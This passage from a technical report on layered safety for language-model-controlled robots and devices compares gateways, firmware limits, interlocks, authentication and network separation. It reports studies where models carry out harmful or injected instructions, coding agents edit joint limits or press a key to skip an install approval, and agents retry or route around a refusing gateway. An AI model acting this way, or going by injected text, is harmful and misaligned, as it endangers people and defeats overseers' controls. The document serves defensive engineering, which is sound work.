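A language model can also judge whether a plan is harmful before the robot carries it out. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested this as a defence against attacks like the one with the knife. They started with 750 household plans written for a simulator and inserted harmful actions, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave or pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the harder plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

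The reviewer either read the whole plan at once or used PROTEA, which checks one step at a time and keeps a record of how each step has changed the room. The record matters because throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has put someone's medicine in it. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the reviewer flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that really were harmful:

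| Reviewing model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

For these three models, checking plans step by step caught no more harmful plans than reading each plan whole, and it raised more false alarms. The models flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away, or for turning on a light twice. Step-by-step checking helped three other models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan.

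Even a reviewer with the best of these figures would raise many false alarms in a home. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini's precision of 93% and recall of 96% would mean that it flagged about 7% of the harmless plans. At that rate, if one plan in 1,000 were harmful, it would stop about 73 harmless plans for each harmful one it caught. With step-by-step review, it would stop more than 400.

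The reviewing models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the models were given a correct written description of every object in the room, which a real robot would have to produce from its cameras. Robocurve's blurred images show how much can go wrong in that step. The researchers used a real robot to show that a harmful plan could be carried out, but they tested the defence only on written plans.

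The question the software asks the model may matter as much as the choice of reviewer. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of an inexpensive arm and instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket". The software repeatedly asked the model for the next motion, and the only alternative was a function for goals that could not be achieved. Astra refused none of the 15 hazardous instructions and completed the harm in four cases. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares the same kind of request in text, in simulation and on real arms, with six models and 864 real trials, and reports a similar result.

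Before the first motion, Grover then asked the same model, with the same camera images, whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. The test covered only three hazardous tasks, and the 95% interval for the share of hazardous instructions it catches is 80% to 100%. But the check needs no second model, and a developer can add it in a few lines of code.

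Because the check uses the robot's own images, edited images would probably defeat it. A check made only before the first motion also misses hazards that arise later, such as the robot knocking over the culture. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that keeps checking while the robot works. In a trial on a real arm, it stopped the robot from swinging a knife and from throwing a wooden block from a height. Two tasks are too few to estimate an error rate. Both times, the guardrail stopped the arm after it had picked up the object, so the robot also needs a safe way to put the object down.

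## Commands that do not pass through the gateway

Confirmation prompts, narrow permissions and models that review commands work only on those that pass through the software applying these checks. Most devices can also receive commands in other ways.

### Other routes to the same heater

Suppose the immersion heater has a network connection, and its gateway allows 15 minutes of heating between refills. The gateway does not check commands that arrive by these routes:

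| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The maker's app or cloud service | Someone switches the heater on from a phone |
| A local radio or cable | Another device on the same serial cable sends a power command |
| Another program on the gateway's computer | A home-automation script contacts the heater directly |
| A command line that the model can use | The model runs the maker's command-line tool instead of calling the approved function |
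| A maintenance or update connection | A technician replaces the firmware, and with it the heater's own limits |

Most of these routes exist for good reasons, but they can cause trouble even without an attacker. For example, heating that someone starts from the phone does not count towards the 15 minutes.

Owners often do not know every route by which commands can reach their equipment. In July 2026, attackers took over equipment at more than 30 Minnesota water systems within two days, without using conventional software vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*. The article adds that seven in ten exposed units of one common industrial controller were online through mobile networks. Contractors often install the modems for these connections, sometimes without documenting them.

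The command-line route matters most for coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code. If the maker's tool is installed and logged in, the agent can use it like any other program. Even an agent that is not hostile may look for another way to finish its task after the gateway refuses a call, and find one.

### DCP's single trust boundary

The Device Context Protocol depends on its gateway more than most designs do, and Yang calls it the "sole trust boundary". The gateway checks the token, the permission and the range, and the lamp treats every frame it receives as having passed those checks.

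The frame does not contain the session's token. Unless the developer turns on the optional authentication code, anyone can work out the frame's contents from the public specification and the function's name. A program that can write to the lamp's cable can therefore send the `reboot` command that the gateway refused in all 138 of Yang's test calls.

Yang gives up defence in depth so that devices can use cheap chips, which is sensible if a private cable inside one box connects the lamp to the gateway. But the same frames also travel over Bluetooth and through message brokers, where other equipment may be able to send them. Yang recommends the authentication code for shared channels but does not require it.

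Leaving the code off saves no storage, because the current firmware always includes the software for checking it. Turning it on lengthens a typical brightness command from 19 to 35 bytes. The extra 16 bytes take about 1.4 milliseconds to send at 115,200 bits per second, the speed of Yang's test cable. A command and its reply take about 15.6 milliseconds.

The main drawback is that someone must configure both ends by hand, and a mistake makes the lamp ignore every command. Yang leaves open whether DCP should adopt something closer to Matter's approach, in which a device goes through a joining procedure once.

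### A microscope plug-in that trusts its own computer

NUANCE-MCP, the microscope server from Northwestern University, has a similar weak point. Many microscope makers offer their programming functions only inside their own control software, so dos Reis and Dravid designed a plug-in that runs there. The server checks each call against the schema, then contacts the plug-in through the loopback address, which by default only programs on the same computer can reach.

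The plug-in accepts commands from any program that connects to it. Another program on that computer could send it a command to tilt to 95 degrees, and the schema's limit of 80 would not apply. The microscope's own limits might still stop the movement.

Dos Reis and Dravid acknowledge this limitation and leave rogue programs and repeated messages to future work. To exploit it, an outsider would first have to run code on the instrument's computer. Their earlier releases accepted connections from the whole network by default, so the present default is an improvement. A laboratory that opens the link to its network has to add authentication itself.

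Requiring an attacker to run code on the computer protects well against outsiders, but not against a coding agent that already runs code there. The NUANCE-MCP design runs the language model on the instrument's workstation because many laboratories forbid connecting that workstation to cloud services. The model can call only the server's functions. If a scientist later installs a coding agent on the same workstation to help with data analysis, the agent can reach the plug-in without going through the server.

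### Coding agents with a robot arm

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested what coding agents do when they control a robot. Each agent had a command line, access to files, and a robot interface for taking pictures, reading the arm's position and moving it. The agents wrote programs and ran them on the robot. Each agent was OpenAI's Codex running one of three OpenAI models.

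The 36 tasks took place in a simulator and were of three kinds. Some were ordinary requests in a hazardous scene, such as turning on an induction hob with an empty pot on it. Others were openly harmful requests. In the rest, the user's request was harmless, but an email, an update notice or the robot's own driver software contained hostile instructions. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unsafe outcome:

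| Model | Hazardous scene | Harmful request | Hostile text | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 50% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 71% | 82% | 80% |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. In the remaining runs, the agent tried and failed, for example because it could not manage the movement. Astra's rise from 72% to 94% at higher effort therefore came from completing more of the tasks it attempted.

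The percentages are based on few tasks. They are consistent with 17 tasks with a hazardous scene, eight harmful requests and 11 tasks with hostile text, each run once, so a single task changes a rate in the hostile-text column by nine points. In three of the five rows, the figures fit seven harmful requests instead of eight, and Sun and Zhang do not explain the difference. "Unsafe" also covers swear words and a Nazi flag on a whiteboard, so the rates do not measure physical danger alone.

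The only safeguard in Sun and Zhang's experiment was the model's own judgement. They did not test a gateway, a device-side limit or a second model as a reviewer. The results are good evidence against relying on the model's judgement, but they cannot show how many of the unsafe outcomes a gateway would have prevented.

In this set-up, the robot's joint limits and speed caps were in a configuration file that the agents could edit. In one task, an email falsely claimed that a joint could turn only 40 degrees, to make the agent lower the limit from 320. Lowering the limit makes the arm less useful and endangers nobody, but an agent that can lower it can also raise it, and the new value stays in force for later sessions.

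In another task, an email asks the robot to press Enter on a keyboard while the screen shows a prompt to install malicious software. Coding agents normally have to ask the user before they install something, and the keystroke bypasses that step. Physical reset buttons have the same weakness if a robot can reach them. A model that can only send messages can't press the heater's reset button, but one that controls an arm in the same kitchen can.

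Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real arm with Astra, once each, and the agent carried out the harmful action every time. In three tasks it made offensive drawings. In another it rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue, and in the fifth it tipped water over a module. The paper's text describes the water task as carrying a cup past the module, but a figure caption gives the instruction as pouring the water onto it. If the caption is right, the agent could have recognised the harm from the instruction alone, without inspecting the scene.

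### Heating in Lviv and freezers in France

Industrial plants had this problem long before language models. Many use Modbus, a 1979 protocol for communication between controllers and other equipment. An ordinary Modbus message has no field for a password or signature, so a controller usually carries out a correctly formed command from anyone who can reach it.

In January 2024, attackers disrupted a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes the attack using details from Ukraine's security service. The company had not properly separated its heating controllers from the rest of its network, and the attackers sent Modbus commands straight to them. The controllers reported wrong measurements, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days. Graham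 and colleagues conclude that the attackers used FrostyGoop, malware that sends Modbus commands.

The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on, so its staff could not see what the controllers were doing. A gateway that reads the device's state before each command would have lost access to that state too.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Trout Software summarises an account from SCADASEC in which the attack affected only 324 heating units and full supply returned within thirteen hours. According to that account, there is also no clear evidence that the controllers ran any physical process, since such devices mainly read heat meters. If this is right, the attack is weaker evidence about direct commands than Graham and colleagues believe.

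The most recent comparable attacks changed the settings of refrigeration equipment. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders reached the controllers of freezers and refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, according to Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde. Some units went from −27 °C to more than 50 °C, and the overheating caused at least 15 fires. On 9 November, the French government formally accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that another attack set cold rooms at France's blood service to 110 °C.

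No freezer needs a set-point of 50 °C, so a single check against a limit on the equipment would block it, provided the attackers could not change the limit as well. Five US agencies gave similar advice on 5 November, telling operators to set reasonable limits for the devices downstream of the controllers and to add alerts for deviations, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026).

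The agencies also warned that attackers may force units to heat and defrost continuously. Defrosting is a normal function that warms the coils for a while, so a limit on the set-point does not prevent this attack. The freezer would also need a maximum defrosting time and a thermal cut-out on the defrosting heater.

### Attacks on the safety controller

Attackers can also change the device-side protection. In 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON to do this to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which shut the process down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

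The attackers moved from the office network through the control network to the safety controllers. The malware altered the controllers' firmware in memory, according to *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that uses another name for the malware. The attackers could then run their own code on the controllers by sending them messages.

The malware contained mistakes, and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. According to the FBI, the attackers had complete remote control of a system whose failure in an emergency could have killed people. A protective system on separate hardware is not independent if someone can reprogram it over the same network.

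Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) examines a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that has targeted water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. According to the summary of the findings in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group rewrote control and safety logic on controllers that were reachable from the internet. As a result, alarms were degraded and operators lost their view and control of the equipment.

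TRITON required malware written for one model of safety controller. The newer attackers needed no custom malware and probably connected with the ordinary software engineers use to program such controllers, so their traffic could look like authorised work.

### Commands that the device can authenticate

The most direct remedy is for the device to check who sent each command, using an authentication code like DCP's. A program without the shared key can still send commands to the heater, but it cannot produce a valid code.

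The code does not show that a command is new. Someone on the same radio channel could record a valid command for 100% power and send it again the next day. To prevent this, the gateway numbers its commands, and the device refuses any command whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If a developer used DCP's two-byte sequence number for this and the gateway sent one command per second, the numbers would run out after about 18 hours. The gateway and device would then need a new key, because restarting the numbers under the old key would make old recordings valid again.

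Authentication also cannot guarantee that a message arrives. *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a laboratory study in which University of British Columbia researchers blocked selected encrypted messages in models of a water plant. A simulated valve stayed open more than nine minutes longer than intended, although the researchers could not read the messages. An attacker would need to control a router on the messages' route. A heater with a maximum running time in its firmware would switch off even if someone blocked the "off" command.

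Finally, the code shows only that the gateway sent the command. It does not stop a permitted call prompted by hostile text, and neither does a lock's PIN stored in the gateway.

### Keys that the model cannot read

Authentication forces commands through the gateway only if no other program has the key. If the gateway keeps the key in a file and a coding agent runs under the same user account, the agent can read the file and sign its own commands. Running the gateway under a separate account helps, and running it on a separate small computer is better. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common direction in recent work, which is to use software structure rather than the prompt to separate the model from the programs that act for it.

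Each device should also have its own key. If a manufacturer puts the same key into every heater of one model, anyone who extracts it from one heater can command all of them.

The maker's app is harder to handle, because it needs some way to send valid commands. If it has its own key, it becomes a second gateway with its own rules and count of heating minutes. The maker could instead have the app send its requests to the home's gateway. The gateway's rules would then apply to the app too, but the phone could not control the heater when the gateway was off.

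### Separate networks

An owner can also put the devices on a network that only the gateway can reach, which helps with old equipment that cannot check a code. For refrigeration controllers, the US agencies recommend a separate virtual network. It can share cables with the office network, and its switches keep the traffic apart. For safety controllers, the FBI recommends an isolated network. If another program needs data from these controllers, a one-way link can let readings out and nothing in. A lamp could not use a one-way link because it has to receive commands.

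Many owners can disconnect equipment quickly when they have a reason to. After the autumn attacks, the security company Censys found 53% fewer refrigeration controllers from the two affected product lines on the internet, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Censys considers the drop consistent with owners or providers taking the controllers offline.

A list of permitted network addresses is a weaker form of separation, because an intruder inside the service company can send commands from a permitted address. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advised operators to treat such lists as temporary. In a home, full separation may disable a cheap device that works only through its maker's cloud.

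### Physical switches for reprogramming

The safety controllers in the TRITON attack had a key switch on the front with a position for programming. According to CISA's advisory, the malware works only if the switch is in that position. The switch therefore protects the plant only if staff turn the key back after each change. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is set to "PROGRAM". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises removing the key and locking it away.

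A manufacturer could give a heater a simple version of this switch. The firmware would accept an update only within ten minutes of someone pressing a recessed button. But the manufacturer could not then install an urgent correction on heaters whose owners never press the button.

Signed updates avoid that problem, because the device accepts new firmware only with the manufacturer's digital signature. A signature alone would not have prevented the downgrade in Lviv if the older version was genuine, so the device should also refuse any version older than the one it has. Owners then cannot return to the previous version if an update is faulty. The manufacturer can also store a few limits, such as the heater's maximum temperature, in memory that no update can change. It has to be sure of those numbers, because it can correct a mistake only by replacing the part.

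## Which layer stops which harm, and how the layers combine

A maximum temperature that no update can change still protects the heater after an intruder has replaced the rest of the firmware, but it does not stop the heater from bringing water to 98 °C when a parent wanted 98 °F. Every layer has gaps like this, and the table below lists them for the eight classes of harmful command.

The table assumes that each layer is well implemented and works alone. Both gateways have complete schemas and check permissions. The firmware has limits like the immersion heater's, and the interlock is a cut-out, limit switch or guard with its own wiring.

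| Class | Stateless gateway | Stateful gateway | Firmware limits | Separate interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed message | Stops: the message fails the schema | Stops: same check | Stops in part: refuses what it cannot decode, but may misread the rest | Does not stop: receives no messages |
| Unknown or ungranted function | Stops: the function is not in the manifest or the token | Stops: same check | Stops in part: lacks the unknown function, but usually has no record of permissions | Does not stop: receives no messages |
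| Out-of-range value | Stops: the manifest declares the range | Stops: same check | Stops: has its own range | Stops in part: acts only at an extreme |
| In-range value in the wrong unit or for the wrong target | Stops in part: needs a unit field or a function for each purpose | Stops in part: also catches large jumps and some changed targets | Does not stop: the value is valid here too | Does not stop: the machine stays within its normal range |
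| Value harmful in the present state | Does not stop: has no readings | Stops in part: readings may be old or wrong | Stops in part: covers only what the device can measure | Stops in part: covers one hazard, such as overheating |
| Harmful sequence, rate or duration | Stops in part: can limit the duration in one message | Stops in part: covers several devices, but only commands it forwards | Stops in part: covers commands from every route, but only on its own device | Stops in part: acts only at an extreme |
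| Permitted action that serves the wrong person or moment | Does not stop: the call is valid | Stops in part: can hold the command until a person approves | Stops in part: only if it requires a PIN or a button press | Stops in part: a guard can separate people from a blade |
| Command that never passes the gateway | Does not stop | Does not stop: a later reading may reveal the change | Stops in part: its limits still apply, and a code can exclude unknown senders | Stops in part: covers its own hazard, unless someone can reprogram it |

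### Where no layer is enough

No layer fully stops any of the last five classes of harm. The first three are the easiest to test, so a gateway's refusal rate in tests mostly reflects how well it stops those three. Yang's prompt-injection test falls partly in the second row of the table and partly in the seventh. In 7 of the 160 calls, the model followed the hostile text and called `reboot` without permission, and the gateway refused all seven. In the other 153, the model put the hostile text into the lamp's label, which it had permission to change. The gateway refused 118 of these (77%).

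A stateful gateway does better than a stateless one in only two rows, and even there it stops the harm only in part. The system in *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) checks the preconditions of each action before several devices carry it out, but it does not inspect the results or check the state again afterwards. If somebody lifts the immersion heater out of the water a minute after the check, the heater stays on until another layer stops it. The system got every required action right in its tests, but the tests contained no explicit safety policies, so the result mostly shows that it acts only when preconditions are met and reacts to the right event.

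The fourth row is the weakest, because neither device-side layer helps. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) separates four questions about a plan: whether its structure is valid, whether it matches what the operator meant, whether the robots can physically follow it, and whether the specified events then happen. A valid structure does not establish any of the other three. In the *SafeOrchestrate* tests, a model without the system's checks confused `turnOnAC`, which switches on an air conditioner, with `getIsOnAC`, which only reports whether it is on. Both are real functions with no numeric value to check, so a schema accepts either.

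The interlock's mark in the seventh row is justified even though an interlock has no information about people or their wishes. A food processor's lid switch works whoever sent the command, because the harm always involves an open lid. An interlock cannot prevent an unwanted unlocking, which has no such physical sign.

In the sixth row, a stateful gateway and the firmware cover different cases. The gateway can check another device, such as the pump in the heater's circuit, while the firmware also counts heating that somebody started from a phone. A developer who can add only one layer behind a stateful gateway gains the most where the two layers overlap least.

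### Why two layers miss more than the product of their miss rates

Suppose, for illustration, that a gateway misses 10% of harmful commands and the device's own limits miss 1%. If the two layers' misses are independent, the device's limits also miss 1% of the harmful commands that get past the gateway, so 0.1% of all harmful commands (10% × 1%) pass both layers.

Now suppose that the firmware's developer copied a maximum from the gateway's manifest, and that the number in the manifest is too high. Any command between the right maximum and the wrong one passes both checks. If a fifth of the device's misses come from this mistake, the results for 100,000 harmful commands are:

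| | Independent misses | One wrong limit in both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the device misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, missed by the gateway because of the same limit | 0 | 200 |
| Of these, missed by the gateway for other reasons | 100 | 80 |
| Commands that pass both layers | 100 (0.1%) | 280 (0.28%) |

The general formula is

> joint miss rate = *D* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *G*),

where *D* is the device's miss rate, *G* the gateway's, and *s* the share of the device's misses that the gateway is certain to miss too. The first term does not depend on *G*. If the developer improves the gateway until it misses only 1%, the joint rate falls from 0.28% to about 0.21%. Correcting the shared limit, with the gateway left as it is, brings it down to about 0.1%.

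The layers can share a weakness even if nobody copied a number from one to the other. If half of the device's misses are unlock commands that neither layer can judge, *s* is 0.5 and the joint miss rate is 0.55%. You can't see this in average miss rates, because they combine classes that both layers handle well with classes that neither can handle.

A model can also try again after a refusal. If it makes five different attempts, each with a 0.28% chance of passing both layers, the chance that at least one passes is about 1.4%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check what agents do, describes a test in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions in business software. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of software, and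 Dantas and colleagues call for it to be repeated. A gateway can limit the problem by sending the request to the user after, say, two safety refusals, instead of letting the model keep trying versions until one passes.

### Separate sources for the limits

Liu and colleagues generated the planner's prompt and the Robot Orchestrator's checks from one file, so a mistake in that file affects both. Their simulated rover could drive to coordinates between −6 and 10 metres. If somebody had typed 100 instead of 10, the planner would have offered a destination 90 metres outside the area, and the orchestrator would have approved it. Only a check that does not use the file could still refuse it. The robot's own navigation service, which rejected two malformed destinations in their tests, might provide such a check.

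The firmware's author can base its limits on the machine's data sheet and on tests of what damages the machine, while the gateway's author can base its limits on what users need. This is one way to keep the sources of the two sets of limits separate. Matter's two pairs of thermostat limits are already divided this way.

This conflicts somewhat with the advice that a gateway should read its limits from the device so that its copy doesn't become outdated. A gateway can do both by reading the device's limits, keeping its own narrower ones, and applying whichever is stricter. It should also alert somebody if its own limit is wider than the device's, so that a person can find out which number is wrong. Copying the device's limit automatically would spread any mistake in it.

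Layers that share a sensor can fail together. A stateful gateway usually gets the water temperature from the heater's firmware, so if the sensor sticks at 20 °C, both layers act on the wrong temperature. A cut-out with its own metal strip does not depend on that sensor.

Developers should also test the device without the gateway. Because the gateway normally refuses a command for 150% power, nobody finds out that the firmware doesn't limit power. The Therac-20's protective circuits hid a software fault in a similar way for years. On a test bench, an engineer can connect directly to the heater and send it every kind of command that the gateway would refuse.

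A gap can also open when the people who build each layer expect the other layer to do the checking. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the Advanced Photon Source, the synchrotron near Chicago. Their BAIT MCP server passes an assistant's requests to the software that runs experiments. It has no human approval step because they want the assistant's application to ask the operator. They warn that an application without that step will move equipment with nobody reviewing the command. A server could reduce this risk by refusing commands that change anything until an administrator has confirmed, in the server's configuration, that the application asks for approval.

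### Other differences between the layers

| | Gateway | Firmware | Separate interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the request | Session, permissions, sometimes the user's words | The command only | None |
| Age of its readings | Seconds to minutes | A fraction of a second | Reacts directly to the machine |
| Correcting a wrong limit | Edit one file | Update every device, or change a stored setting | Adjust or replace the part |
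| Cost | One computer for many devices | A little storage, perhaps a sensor | A part in every device |
| Record of events | Who asked for what, and why it refused | What the device did, if it keeps a log | Usually none |
| A wrong refusal | An error message, often followed by another attempt | A failed command | A stopped machine, often until a person resets it |

The age of the readings matters most when a language model chooses the settings. In the mathematical framework of Du and Chan, the model's choice is based on data from before it began to compute, and that choice stays in force until the next one arrives. If a model needs ten seconds and runs once a minute, the setting in force is based on readings between 10 and 70 seconds old. In 70 seconds, the 1,000-watt heater warms a litre of water by about 17 °C. If a call to the model fails, the old setting stays in force and its readings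 get even older, so the fast limits have to be on the device.

Gateways are much easier to correct than devices. Yang's two rules for text fields took 12 lines of code and five tests, and no lamp needed new firmware. But this also means that a careless edit or an intruder can loosen every device's limits at once. Du and colleagues recommend that facilities review each new version of their tools, control who can release it, and keep a way to return to the previous one.

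The cost of a safeguard depends on how many devices the manufacturer makes. If a company sells 100,000 heaters, the engineering time for a firmware limit costs almost nothing per heater, while a cut-out at 50 cents each would add 50,000 dollars. A laboratory with one unusual instrument may find firmware changes unaffordable or impossible, and a rule in the gateway may be all it can add. Du and colleagues put limits on travel, speed, exposure and command rate in the firmware or control system "whenever possible", and otherwise in the code of the tools.

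They also suggest a cheap intermediate layer for facilities that run EPICS, the control software used at the Advanced Photon Source. A separate network gateway lets agents read from a list of named channels and write only to the few a task needs. The restriction holds even if a model writes its own script and opens a new connection, provided the gateway is the only path from the agent's computer to the control system. The gateway also gives the facility one place to log and slow down the agents' traffic. Human operators still use other connections, so the limits in the control system remain necessary.

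A gateway's log alone can be misleading, because a device can accept a command and still fail to do the task. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper closes on air. The controller reports a completed movement and the planner reports that every function call succeeded, but the cup is still on the table. Their software, PhyAgentOS, therefore collects evidence after each task before it records a success. Comparing the gateway's log with the device's can also reveal actions that bypassed the gateway. If a door's log shows the bolt moving at 03:10 and the gateway has no unlock request from that time, somebody used a key or another route.

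Wrong refusals add up across layers. If the gateway wrongly refuses 2% of harmless commands and the device 0.5%, together they refuse about 2.5%, or one a day in a household that sends 40 commands a day. An owner annoyed by this may switch off the gateway's checks, leaving only the device's limits. It is often better to give the device wide limits, which rarely refuse anything reasonable, and keep the strict ones in the gateway, where a refusal can include an explanation.

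### Cooling a data centre

Google combined the two layers years before language models operated equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Google in which neural networks control the cooling. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predict how each possible combination of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software discards actions in which it has low confidence. It then checks the best remaining actions against safety constraints that the data centre's operators wrote.

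The cloud software sends the approved actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. If the AI system violates a constraint, control automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, with the ordinary rules as the simple controller.

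The division of work is sensible because predictions for the whole cooling plant need a large computer, while the local system still works if the connection to the cloud fails. Gamble and Gao do not explain who writes the local constraints. If the operators write both lists from the same document, one mistake can pass both checks. Gamble and Gao also do not report how many actions the local system refused, which would show how much the second check added.

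The companies say their engineers deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Even so, by the companies' own figures, its improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The five-minute cycle also suits only equipment that changes slowly, unlike the immersion heater.

### Osprey at particle accelerators

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes software from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for building assistants in places such as accelerator control rooms. It runs at the laboratory's Advanced Light Source, which supplies beams to more than 40 experimental stations. The language model writes a complete plan before it calls any function, and the operator can approve, edit or reject each step. Analysis can run in a read-only mode, and any operation that changes the control system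 needs a person's approval. The model's code runs in a container, which restricts what the code can reach on the computer.

In one example, an operator asked the assistant to test whether the gaps of the accelerator's insertion devices affect the size of the beam. Insertion devices are rows of magnets that make the electrons give off X-rays. The assistant looked up the largest and smallest gaps of the previous three days, wrote a script that moves each device between them and back, and measured the beam. The operator asked for 30 positions across the range, with a five-second wait and then five measurements at five per second at each. Covering the range in both directions means about 60 stops of six seconds each, or six minutes per device, plus the time to move.

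One approval therefore covers about 60 commands to each device, and the person approving reviews a script instead of the individual commands. A mistake in the script is easy to overlook, so the control system's own limits have to catch it. The script's range came from the accelerator's recent history, which is separate from those limits, but a faulty value in the archive would have widened it. Hellert and colleagues mention "safe operating boundaries" but do not list them or report any tests with harmful commands. The successful sweep is weak evidence about safety, but good evidence that the assistant saves time, since an expert would need a couple of hours to prepare the same measurement.

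Operators can also change the approval settings with a short typed command while Osprey is running. This is convenient, but the model must have no way to enter such a command.

Du and colleagues report that several accelerators were using Osprey by September 2026. At Argonne, it mostly reads data, and the few changes it makes are restricted to a list of permitted channels, with a limit for each. Starting with mostly read-only access is sensible because the facility can examine the model's mistakes before any reach a magnet.

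### A lamp, a door lock and a heater

Almost all the harm a lamp can do is in the first three rows of the table, so a stateless gateway can prevent most of it. The gateway needs a range for the brightness, a unit in the field's name, and everyday permissions that leave out `reboot`. The firmware should repeat the range check. It should also limit how often the brightness can change, because rapid flashing can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, and a gateway that checks each message separately would approve every flash. The lamp needs an authentication code only if other equipment shares its connection, and it needs no interlock beyond its ordinary electrical protection.

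A mistake with a lamp is also minor enough to allow a crude backup that would be unacceptable for a lock. The Babeș-Bolyai University slides suggest that if the language model does not answer within three seconds, the gateway could look for the words "light" and "on" in the request and switch the light on. The request "Don't leave the light on" would then switch it on, which is annoying but harmless.

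For a door lock, the seventh and eighth rows matter most. A stateful gateway should issue a permission that covers one door and one unlocking and expires after a few minutes, and it should hold the command until the owner approves it on a phone. The slides propose a yes-or-no approval request of this kind. If nobody answers within a minute, the gateway should refuse the command. The host should also require fresh approval if the model has read an email or a calendar entry in the same conversation.

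The lock's firmware should accept only authenticated, numbered commands. It can also relock the door after a set time and keep its own log. The mechanical part should let people inside open the door by hand when the electronics fail. An assistant should check the bolt's position before it reports success. Yang notes that DCP cannot yet treat "turn off every light and lock the front door" as a single operation, so the lights may go out while the door stays unlocked.

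A heater or motor, by contrast, needs its main protection on the device. The firmware should check that commands are within range, limit the running time, measure the temperature or position, and stop the device when the heartbeat stops. As a backup to the firmware, a heater needs a cut-out that a person resets by hand, and a motor needs limit switches that interrupt its power directly. A motor that can reach people also needs a guard or a separate safety controller. A manufacturer should fit these parts even if the product ships with an excellent gateway, because commands sent through a cable or an app may bypass it.

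The gateway still helps with the fourth row, where the device's limits do not. It can require a unit, offer separate functions for warming and boiling, and show the user the converted value. It can also make sure a pump is running before a heater starts. If the reply to a heating command gets lost, the gateway should read the heater's state before resending the command, because the heater may already be on. Only a person at the machine, with a key or a cable, should be able to reset the cut-out or raise the firmware's limits.
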